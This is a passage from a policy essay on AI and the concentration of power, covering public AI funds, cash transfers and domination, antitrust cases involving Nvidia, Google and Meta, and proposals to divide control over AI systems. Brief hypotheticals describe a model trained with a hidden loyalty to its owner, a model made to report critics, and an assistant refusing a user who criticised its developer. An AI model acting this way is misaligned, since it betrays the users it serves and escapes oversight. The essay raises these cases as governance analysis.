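Congress could still give the public a share of AI profits without giving the president more votes, most simply by making the new shares non-voting. But that would leave a founder's power untouched, and the public could not make the company pay dividends unless the law or the terms of the shares required them. The government would also still have a conflict of interest. If a safety rule cost a company $10 billion in profit, a fund with half the shares would bear $5 billion of the loss.

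A government can keep the votes attached to its shares but have independent trustees cast them instead of politicians. The United States did this in 2009, after it rescued the insurer AIG in the financial crisis. It put its stake of almost 80 per cent into a trust, and three trustees chosen by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York voted the shares. They had to act in the Treasury's interests, which mostly meant getting its money back. Trustees for an AI fund would also have to weigh profit against safety and jobs, and voters who disagreed with their decisions could not easily remove them. A separate trust for each company would prevent one group of trustees from controlling every competitor, but Congress would have more trustees to choose and supervise.

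Norway relies on small stakes and published rules. Its central bank manages the oil fund under a mandate from the finance ministry and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company. It publishes its voting decisions five days before each shareholder meeting. An ethics council can recommend excluding companies for their products, such as tobacco, or their conduct, such as serious human rights abuses, but the central bank makes the final decision.

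These rules leave the fund too weak to check a determined founder. In November 2025 it voted its stake of about 1 per cent in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk potentially worth $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour. Excluding a company from the fund does even less to check control, because the fund sells its shares to another investor and the company's managers stay in charge.

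The rules have not kept politics out altogether, either. The same month, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the criteria, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to sell its largest technology holdings.

Norway also bars the fund from buying shares in Norwegian companies, so its government seldom regulates a business that the fund partly owns. An American AI fund would mainly hold shares in companies that the American government regulates, buys from and sometimes investigates.

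## Whether payments leave domination in place or strengthen it

A public fund could pay every resident a dividend from AI and still leave whoever directs the AI as powerful as before. Some critics argue that payments can even make a powerful person harder to remove, because payments last only as long as the payer wants to pay, and people who depend on a payer resist him less. If both premises are true, sharing AI's gains to remedy domination can entrench it.

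Huang and Manning make a similar argument about basic income. If a government introduces it only after inequality has become extreme, the people who need it will have little bargaining power to keep it adequate or stable. Governments now listen to citizens partly because they depend on their taxes, a point Huang and Manning make by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation". If citizens instead depend on government payments, they expect citizens to become "passive recipients or clients".

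The argument that payments strengthen domination fails if either premise is false. If nobody can stop the payments, recipients can oppose the payer without losing the money. If the payer can stop them but recipients oppose him anyway, the payments leave his power unchanged.

### Transfers that stop when the threat passes

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises of money, so they gave poorer people the vote, knowing that the new voters would tax them.

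In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can overthrow it only in some periods, such as during an economic crisis. Each period has the same chance, *q*, of being one of these. When the poor can revolt, the elite can pay them or give them the vote. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it does whichever is necessary to prevent one. Once the threat passes, nothing makes the elite keep paying, so it stops.

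Let *T* be the most the elite can transfer in one period. This amount is limited because, above a certain tax rate, owners move their capital into activities the state cannot tax. Suppose people value a payment one period away at 0.9 of a payment today. A transfer of *T* in every later period would then be worth 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + …, or 9*T* in total. If the elite pay only under threat, and the threat is live in each later period with chance *q*, then their policy is worth *T* + 9*qT* in a period when the threat is live. That is 10*T* if the threat is permanent (*q* = 1) but only 2.8*T* if it returns in one period out of five (*q* = 0.2).

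Suppose a revolution would be worth 5*T* to the poor after the damage it does. Payments can then prevent it only if *q* is at least 0.44. If *q* is lower, the poor revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth the full 10*T* because it lets them set the tax in every period. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, calls this difficulty a commitment problem.

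In this model, a well-organised population is therefore less likely to get the vote. It threatens the elite so often that the elite keeps making payments, and because these payments are dependable, they let the elite keep power.

Acemoglu and Robinson keep *q* constant, which may be wrong for AI. If AI replaces the workers and soldiers whom governments now need, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the threat could disappear. Suppose the threat lasts through this period and the next four, then never returns. Payments that seem worth 10*T* would really be worth about 4.1*T*, and residents who accepted them instead of the vote would have neither after five periods.

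The model's prediction about when the vote arrives is less certain than this arithmetic. People who expect the vote in the next crisis might accept a payment in this one. At *q* = 0.2, a payment now and the vote next time are worth about 7.4*T* together, more than the revolution, so an elite could sometimes delay the vote by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also published a correction to the main proposition of *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* They also assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, although coups have done so.

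### Reform in Britain and Russia

Parliament extended the vote in Britain in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. This sequence fits the idea that votes secure transfers better than promises do.

Scholars dispute whether fear of revolution caused the reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that he wanted to prevent "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey, and finds errors in how they present the evidence.

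A test from Russia gives mixed results. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies (*zemstvos*), which could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each of 365 districts, and the allotments varied widely. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compared these allotments with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got less representation where they had rebelled more often, as the model implies.

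Dower and colleagues then tested the model's explanation. If frequent unrest secures transfers without representation, it should have helped rural schooling most in districts without a zemstvo. They found instead that the relationship between unrest and school growth was more negative in those districts. Organised pressure may therefore protect payments less well than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose, which gives people another reason not to rely on a payer's goodwill.

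### Oil revenue and the "intelligence curse"

Evidence that recipients are less likely to resist comes from states that depend on oil revenue. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries over the period 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, so fewer people demand a say in how they are governed. Oil money can also pay for more police and soldiers.

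Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons that predate their oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests gave slight evidence of a move towards democracy instead.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the long records hide a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took over the industry, oil did seem to hinder transitions to democracy. If this is right, oil is politically harmful mainly when rulers control the revenue.

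Even Ross's original finding is only indirect evidence about recipients. A government that doesn't need taxes can ignore its citizens whether or not it pays them, and its police can arrest people who have never received a benefit. In comparisons between countries, these effects are hard to separate from any reluctance among recipients to criticise the government.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people at progressively higher levels. Once AI earns most of the revenue, governments and companies would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as some oil states have. They warn that today's power structures could then become permanent.

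Drago and Laine mainly fear neglect, whereas the entrenchment argument depends on rulers paying people. A ruler pays for people's cooperation only if he thinks they could cause him trouble. Otherwise, his only reason to pay is kindness. Both accounts could still be right about different periods, since rulers might pay people who can resist and then neglect them once they cannot.

Studies of individual recipients give more direct evidence. Uruguay's government paid poor households a monthly sum for about two and a half years from 2005. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) compared households just poor enough to qualify with those just too well off to qualify. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer that government to the previous one. Their support outlasted the payments, so fear of losing the money cannot fully explain it.

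People may resist a regime less because they are grateful to it or because they fear it, but only fear is a sign of domination. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land redistribution reduced unrest in South Korea and Taiwan, which helps explain why both became democratic only much later. Farmers who own their fields may be less angry with a regime and also less afraid of it. Secure transfers can therefore prolong a regime while leaving people better able to oppose it if they change their minds.

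### Bismarck's social insurance

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, tried to win workers' loyalty with benefits. His government introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Meanwhile, a law in force from 1878 to 1890 banned socialist organisations and meetings.

Workers accepted the insurance but still voted for the socialists. The Social Democrats' share of the national vote rose from about 6 per cent in 1881 to 20 per cent in 1890 and 35 per cent in 1912, when they became the largest party in parliament.

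The design of the insurance made it hard to use against political opponents. The law set out who qualified and for what, so officials could not stop sick pay because of how a worker voted. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions to the sickness funds and chose two-thirds of the representatives who ran them. Social Democrats came to control many of the funds, which gave party members jobs and administrative experience.

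The case has limits as evidence. The pensions were small and began at 70, and the ban on socialist organisations may have angered more workers than the benefits pleased. The party might also have grown even faster without the insurance.

Acemoglu and Robinson treat Germany as an example of an elite that redistributed money to avoid sharing power. Parliament could not appoint ministers, however many seats the socialists won, and full democracy came only after military defeat in 1918. Germany's social insurance did not win loyalty, but it may have helped the regime last longer.

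### Basic income as a power to refuse

Supporters of basic income argue that a guaranteed payment makes people more willing to resist domination. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs holds that freedom requires both the legal right and the means to do what one might want to do. He proposes the highest unconditional income that a society can sustain.

Karl Widerquist argues in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) that people without property must work for someone who has it, because others own everything they need to live. An income that covers basic needs, with no obligation to work, would give them the power to say no. A smaller payment could reduce poverty, but its recipients would still have to accept an employer's terms.

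If Van Parijs and Widerquist are right, refusing to pay people for fear of making them dependent could leave them more dependent. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, also considers redistribution essential for AI to strengthen democracy, because the rich can outbid everyone else for political influence.

But a payment gives its recipients power to refuse other people, not the person who pays them. A woman living on the generous controller's money could leave a violent husband but could not safely defy the controller.

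### Water cisterns and votes in Brazil

A randomised study in north-east Brazil tested whether greater economic security changes how people deal with politicians. Many rural households there depend on favours from local politicians in dry or difficult years. In 2012, 21 per cent of people surveyed asked a candidate for private help, most often with health care or water, and politicians granted a little over half of these requests. Politicians expect support in return, and many residents show it by putting up banners or wearing stickers.

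In *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues worked with a Brazilian charity that builds household water cisterns. Each cistern costs about $1,000 and stores up to 16,000 litres of rainwater from the roof or water delivered by truck. The study covered 1,308 households without a reliable supply of drinking water, in 425 neighbourhood clusters across 40 municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 189 clusters, with 615 households, to receive free cisterns. Local politicians had no say in who received one. Construction began in January 2012, and Brazil held municipal elections that October.

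Over 2012 and 2013, 17.7 per cent of people in the comparison group asked a politician for private help. The rate was 3 percentage points lower among people assigned a cistern. Nearly all of that reduction came from people who had talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign, which the researchers use as a sign of an ongoing exchange of favours for support. Requests in this group fell by 10.9 percentage points, or 38 per cent. The researchers detected no effect among everyone else.

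These figures probably understate the effect of having a cistern, because by late 2012 only 67.5 per cent of the households assigned one had received it, while 20.2 per cent of comparison households had got one from another source.

The ballot is secret, so the researchers matched people to the electronic machines they voted on. The number of cistern recipients voting on each machine varied by chance within a polling place. Being assigned a cistern made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. Turnout hardly changed, and challengers gained about as many votes as mayors lost.

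Votes changed more than requests for favours did. Bobonis and colleagues explain this by comparing the favours to insurance, with votes as the premiums. In any year, more people pay premiums than make a claim.

The voting result is much less precise than the one for requests. Its standard error is 5.8 points, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 points fewer votes for the mayor to 1 point more. A different test, which accounts for the small number of municipalities, gives a p-value of 0.04. In *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, the researchers report that an outside team reproduced their results in 2023.

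Other explanations fit the data less well. Recipients did not think worse of their mayor's honesty or competence, and politicians visited them and offered them handouts as often as before. The cisterns reduced people's dependence on politicians but had no measurable effect on their wealth, so a remedy can reduce domination while doing little about relative decline.

The experiment was also small, with an average of 14 cisterns in municipalities of 49,000 people. If a government gave everyone a cistern, mayors might find other favours to trade. Each mayor also faced a challenger, so recipients could vote for someone else. Residents under a controller without elections could not use greater security in this way.

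A cistern also differs from a monthly payment because it came from a charity and stands in the household's own yard, where a mayor cannot easily take it back.

Uganda's government gave randomly chosen groups of young people one-off business grants of nearly $400 a person, which it could not withdraw once paid. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found in 2018 that recipients became more likely to join, campaign for and vote for the opposition. They suggest that higher incomes made recipients less reliant on political favours.

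### Legal entitlement, independent funding and no discretion

Whether a payment frees its recipients depends largely on what the payer can do to someone who opposes him. He can do less when recipients are legally entitled to the money, when he does not control the source of the funds, and when he has no discretion over who gets paid.

A controller's discretion over payments matters most to individual critics. If he can cut off one person at a time, he can silence people easily, because each target loses everything without anyone else losing money. If the rules give everyone the same amount, he can punish one critic only by stopping everyone's payments, which gives the whole population a reason to resist.

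Mexico's party bosses had discretion over farmers' credit and water, while Bismarck's officials had little over sick pay. Outside scrutiny can also reduce such discretion. *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) found that random audits of Brazilian municipalities led politicians to give out fewer campaign handouts and citizens to ask for fewer favours.

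A payer who treats everyone equally can still stop or reduce everyone's payment at once, so equal treatment does not protect the population as a whole. A legal entitlement helps if a court can enforce it against the payer. But an ordinary statute offers less protection than a constitutional right, because a legislature can override a statutory formula, as Alaska's has done with its dividend.

Independent funding protects people while they wait for a court or an election. If a fund holds 24 months of payments, residents can oppose the controller for two years before they run out of money. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month for two years would cost about $8.2 trillion, more than the $7 trillion that Sanders's office estimates his entire AI fund would be worth. Shares in the controller's companies would be a poor reserve because he could stop their dividends, and their price might collapse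 during the dispute.

A payment with all three features could give residents the power to refuse that Widerquist describes, even against the payer. The generous controller could promise all three features, but he could still freeze the reserve as long as he runs the banks' payment systems, and ignore the entitlement as long as no court can overrule him. Residents could safely rely on the money only after someone took at least the payment systems out of his control and gave a court power over him.

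## Antitrust breakups and structural separation

Antitrust law lets courts take a business away from its owner. Residents would need such a power to exist before they could rely on the generous controller's payments. But under American law, a monopoly is illegal only if the company gained or kept it through improper means, such as contracts that shut out rivals. If the generous controller had gained his monopoly simply by building the best systems, a court would have no antitrust grounds for taking his business away.

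### Four antitrust tools and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The site hosts over three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Authorities could use four tools, each of which would change something different.

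Merger control lets competition authorities block a purchase before it takes effect. Blocking Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would keep Hugging Face independent but leave Nvidia as strong in chips as before. A horizontal breakup divides one company into several that sell the same product, so splitting Nvidia into two chip designers would give its customers a second supplier. Structural separation would bar every chip designer, not just Nvidia, from owning a service like Hugging Face. A conduct order restricts what the owner may do without changing who owns the company. Jensen Huang has promised that developers will not need Nvidia's chips to use Hugging Face, and a conduct order could make that promise enforceable.

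So far, antitrust authorities have only asked questions about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry may lead to nothing, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

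Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it, but regulators can more easily miss smaller deals. Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the software company Run:ai fell below the European Union's revenue threshold, and the European Commission reviewed it only because Italy asked, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). The Commission then approved it. A company can also obtain a rival's technology and staff without buying the rival. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the Justice Department has examined a 2025 agreement in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers.

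### Separation at each layer of the AI industry

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can favour its own business in another. Suppose a cloud provider spends $60 million supplying computing power and charges an independent AI developer $100 million for it. If the provider also develops models, the same computing costs its own team only $60 million, so it can undercut the independent developer by up to $40 million. Structural separation would prevent this by barring the cloud provider from having its own model business.

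| Layers separated | What one company could no longer do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Design AI chips and rent out computing power | Google, Amazon |
| Cloud and models | Rent out computing power and develop models | Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
| Models and applications | Supply a model to other companies and sell its own applications | OpenAI with ChatGPT, SpaceX with Grok Build |
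| Chips and models | Design AI chips and develop or distribute models | Nvidia with Hugging Face, Google |

Narechania and Sitaraman consider separating cloud computing from the layers above it especially useful. That rule might not cover Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, because Nvidia mainly sells chips. The Sanders bill has no rule separating chips from models. Such a rule would cover the purchase, but it would also require Nvidia to give up Nemotron, its family of open-weight models.

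Separation removes a motive for a cloud provider to mistreat customers, but the provider would still have the power to turn away a developer it disliked or charge one developer more than another. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add rules requiring equal access and equal prices.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 shows how owners can get around a separation rule. It barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway would not favour its own coal over other shippers'. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest in its coal. An AI rule that ignored shareholdings would have the same gap. It would miss Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's competition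 authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology companies.

### Rules made in advance and lawsuits afterwards

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer setting rules in advance to bringing lawsuits, partly because American courts make monopoly cases hard to win. If a cloud provider sells below cost until a rival closes, a plaintiff must show that the provider is likely to recover its losses later. If the provider charges competing developers so much that they cannot match its prices, it may not be breaking the law. In a 2009 case about broadband, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to supply its competitors wholesale and so did not have to set prices that let them compete.

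Lawsuits also start after the harm and deal with one company at a time. The businesses best placed to sue may be afraid to, because they buy chips or computing power from the company they would sue. Waiting gives the industry time to become strong enough to block any rule. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is new and cannot easily control it once it is established.

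Among rules set in advance, they consider separation easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator can easily find out whether a company owns a forbidden business, but to detect favouritism it would have to inspect prices, waiting times and contracts.

But a rule made in advance also forbids beneficial combinations. Google began designing AI chips for its own data centres, and those chips now compete with Nvidia's. A strict separation of chips from cloud computing would have protected Nvidia from one of its strongest challengers. Narechania and Sitaraman would not impose that separation for now, because they accept that combining the two may have benefits.

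### The cases against Google and Meta

American enforcers have recently tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

| Case | Filed | Sale the government wanted | Trial court's decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | The Chrome browser | Refused, September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
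| Meta | December 2020 | Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | The AdX advertising exchange | Refused, September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

In the search case, the judge found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, citing growing competition from AI companies such as OpenAI (Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*). Instead, he ordered Google to give rival search engines some of its data and search results. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that preparations were still unfinished nearly a year after the final order. The judge allowed Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, but the government wants an appeals court to stop this (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies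 Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)).

Meta won because its market had changed. It bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but the judge asked whether it had a monopoly at the time of his ruling, and found that it did not because it faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. Koenig's *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal* (2026) describes Meta's defence of that finding on appeal. Meta also argues that friends' posts now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). If that is accurate, the delay may have prevented an unnecessary breakup. Such a delay also means that a company can hold a monopoly for years and keep what it bought.

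The D.C. Circuit will hear the Google and Meta cases in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). Each case will be more than six years old by then.

In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied AdX to the software that publishers use to sell advertising space. She refused to order Google to sell AdX because the government had not shown a "significant causal connection" between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, as an earlier ruling against Microsoft required. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she instead ordered Google to stop the tying and let competing software receive bids from AdX, under the supervision of a monitor who will have access to Google's staff and source code for six years.

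The order could still lower prices. The plaintiffs' own expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut its fee from 20 to about 16.6 per cent, leaving publishers another $3.40 from every $100 of advertising. But *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two Google rulings together change very little. In November the parties were still working out the final judgment, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, and Google plans to appeal against the finding that it broke the law.

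Brinkema wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a forced sale (quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*). Someone concerned with domination cares less about whether Google is trustworthy than about whether anyone can stop it. A monitor who can read the source code is a check in Pettit's sense, but the monitoring covers only one business and ends after six years.

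### AT&T in 1956 and 1984

Courts and settlements have broken up American monopolies, including Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984. AT&T's Bell System provided most of the country's telephone service, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, which invented the transistor.

The government first sued in 1949 to separate AT&T's equipment business from its telephone business. AT&T settled in 1956 and kept both. In return, it agreed to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

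In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and three co-authors compared how often other companies' patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not cover. Innovation building on Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent in the first five years, mainly because of small and young companies. They found no increase in telecommunications equipment, where competitors could use the patents but had almost no customers because Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Bell's own factory.

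Open-weight models resemble those patents, since anyone can build on them without paying. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that people who use these models will still depend on a few chip and cloud companies, and that those companies could favour their own models. They point out that Amazon used the work of open-source developers to build a competing database service, which it sold through its own cloud.

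The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the settlement broke it up. From January 1984, seven regional companies took over local telephone service, while AT&T kept long-distance calls, equipment and Bell Labs. The settlement barred the regional companies from those businesses, so it was mostly a structural separation. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer (2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by about 19 per cent after the breakup because of companies unconnected with Bell. Bell's successors took out fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before. Digital technology was also changing the industry then, so the breakup may not explain the whole increase.

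Customers could now choose their long-distance company, and AT&T's share of that market fell from about 90 per cent to little more than half by the mid-1990s. In most places, though, customers still had only one local telephone company. The breakup had split AT&T's local monopoly into seven regional ones, and state regulators, rather than competitors, continued to restrain them.

The separation lasted about twenty years. A 1996 law let the companies enter one another's businesses, and they began to merge. By the end of 2006, one of the regional companies had bought three others and AT&T itself, whose name it took. Two more had become part of Verizon.

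### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. Breaking up that company raises costs, and the parts are likely to merge or fail. Narechania has argued that machine learning is a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute each of the main reasons for this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

One reason is that training a leading model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so a company with many users can spread the training cost across them. Goldstein and Salib reply that training is a small expense compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures for GPT-5 are $1 billion for training, $5 billion for serving users, and over $10 billion in revenue.

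Two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend a total of $7 billion, compared with $6 billion for one firm. The market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because one firm can serve it for less than two can. But the waste is modest, and even four firms would spend a total of only $9 billion, which is less than the revenue.

The result depends heavily on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. If a competitor had to repeat all that research, the two firms would together spend about $12 billion, while a single firm would spend about $7 billion.

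Goldstein and Salib expect competitors to avoid much of this expense by following the leaders. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes its research costs, but other companies can now use what it learned. A leader can therefore charge a monopoly price only for capabilities its followers don't yet have.

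Another argument for natural monopoly is that more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method depends more on good problems than on user data. Their reply addresses the quality of the model but not how hard it is for users to leave a personal agent.

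The argument from present concentration starts from the small number of frontier developers, which Goldstein and Salib put at about four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. All four released new leading models in August or September 2026. Goldstein and Salib see the changes in who leads and the falling prices as signs of fierce competition. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 at its release and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

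They suggest that four firms may even be close to the best number, because some competition pushes firms to innovate and some profit rewards them for it. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would recommend doing nothing for now.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib discuss only models, and they concede that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before DeepSeek released V3, and they are most concerned with chips and cloud computing. If Goldstein and Salib are right about models, breaking up OpenAI would achieve little, but separating cloud computing from models could still protect the competition among models that they describe.

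### Market power, wages and prices

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) that market power in AI affects who gains when AI replaces workers. An AI supplier with little competition can keep most of the savings, so wages may fall without a matching fall in prices.

Suppose a business pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $20 in computing costs. A monopoly supplier can charge $95, so the business saves $5 and the supplier keeps $75. If competition pushes the price towards $20, the business saves almost $80, and competition in its own market can force it to pass the savings on to customers. The worker loses the job in both cases, but with competition the things he buys become cheaper. An antitrust measure can therefore reduce relative decline as well as change who has control.

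Competition between AI developers is not enough if they all buy from one chip company, because that company can raise its prices and take the $75 instead. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this possibility.

### Which kinds of domination competition removes

Competition restrains a supplier best when its customers can leave easily. If an accounting assistant starts refusing requests from a café owner who criticised its developer, she can subscribe to another that afternoon. The developer can still interfere with her work, but not with impunity, because it loses her business.

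The café owner needs another supplier that she can realistically switch to. Having seven regional telephone companies did not protect a household that could use only one of them. Similarly, four AI companies could each dominate their own users if switching to another company's agent were too difficult.

She also needs a supplier that decides independently. If each of four companies had a one-in-ten chance of refusing her, and they decided separately, the chance that all four refused would be one in 10,000. If they all followed the same list of unwelcome customers, that chance would be one in ten.

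In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America all stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered them to, but American officials had condemned the organisation. Competition did not provide a check, because none of the companies took the chance to win the others' customers. A court did so in 2013, when Iceland's supreme court ordered a local payment company to resume processing the donations because it had broken its contract.

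Competing AI developers can also depend on the same supplier. Mint reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who bought its other products. If Nvidia can decide which developers get chips, it has some power over all of them and, indirectly, over their users. Chips from Google and AMD reduce that power, though many of these chip designers rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

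All four frontier developers are also American companies, so a president who can pressure Nvidia's board can pressure theirs. Splitting the four companies into eight would give him more companies to pressure, but only a court, a legislature or a developer outside his reach could limit what he could demand.

People who are not customers get even less from competition. A welfare office might choose among eight AI suppliers to decide whose benefits to stop, but a claimant cannot choose another welfare office. Competition may make her position worse, because a supplier that refuses to build an intrusive monitoring system will lose the contract to one that agrees. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that earn $10 trillion each, together about 6 per cent of the world economy, with profit margins of only 1 per cent. They say these companies would lack market power yet be "immensely powerful".

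A breakup would weaken the generous controller if it transferred his businesses to several independent owners and let residents choose among them. But if the court case took four or five years, he could stop everyone's payments long before it ended. The authorities would therefore have to use merger control and separation rules to keep him from combining payroll, hospitals and policing under one owner, while they could still refuse him.

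## Dividing the authority to direct powerful AI systems

A breakup leaves each new company with a chief executive who can direct its systems alone. Another way to limit that power is to divide it, so that nobody can train, instruct and deploy a powerful AI system without other people's agreement.

*Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay in support of the proposed American constitution, makes the classic argument for dividing power. Historians usually attribute it to James Madison, who assumed that officials would try to extend their power and wanted to give each branch of government "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The president's veto is one such means, and his motive for using it is that he would lose importance if Congress took over his work. Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible over the others' appointments and pay,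 since few officials defy someone who can replace them.

By this standard, if an AI company's chief executive hires, pays and can overrule its internal safety team, the company has divided the work but not the authority.

### Five functions and who could share them

Directing an AI system involves at least five functions: deciding to train a model, setting its instructions (the standing rules about what it may do and whom it should obey), deciding where to deploy it, checking how it behaves, and halting it if something goes wrong.

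| Function | What a sole holder could do | Who could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give the model a hidden loyalty to himself | A regulator whose permission the developer needs above a set capability |
| Setting instructions | Make the model favour him or report his critics | A board and an outside body that must both approve changes |
| Deployment | Put the model in charge of payroll or policing before anyone has tested it | The legislature, for government uses |
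| Audit | Hide what the tests found | Inspectors whom a court or legislature appoints and pays |
| Halting | Cut people off, or refuse to stop a dangerous system | A regulator, a court and the data centre's operator |

Software can enforce part of this division. A developer can encrypt a model's parameters and split the key among five people, so that any three can unlock the model together but no two can. Once the model is unlocked and running, however, whoever administers the servers may be able to copy it or change its instructions, so somebody has to supervise the administrators too.

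The power to halt an AI system can also be used to dominate people. An official who could switch off the only payroll system would have much the same power over the households paid through it as the system's director. A safer rule would let the official restore the system's previous version but not switch the system off.

### Seizing power without human cooperation

Rulers still depend on soldiers and clerks who can refuse an order. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within three hours, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

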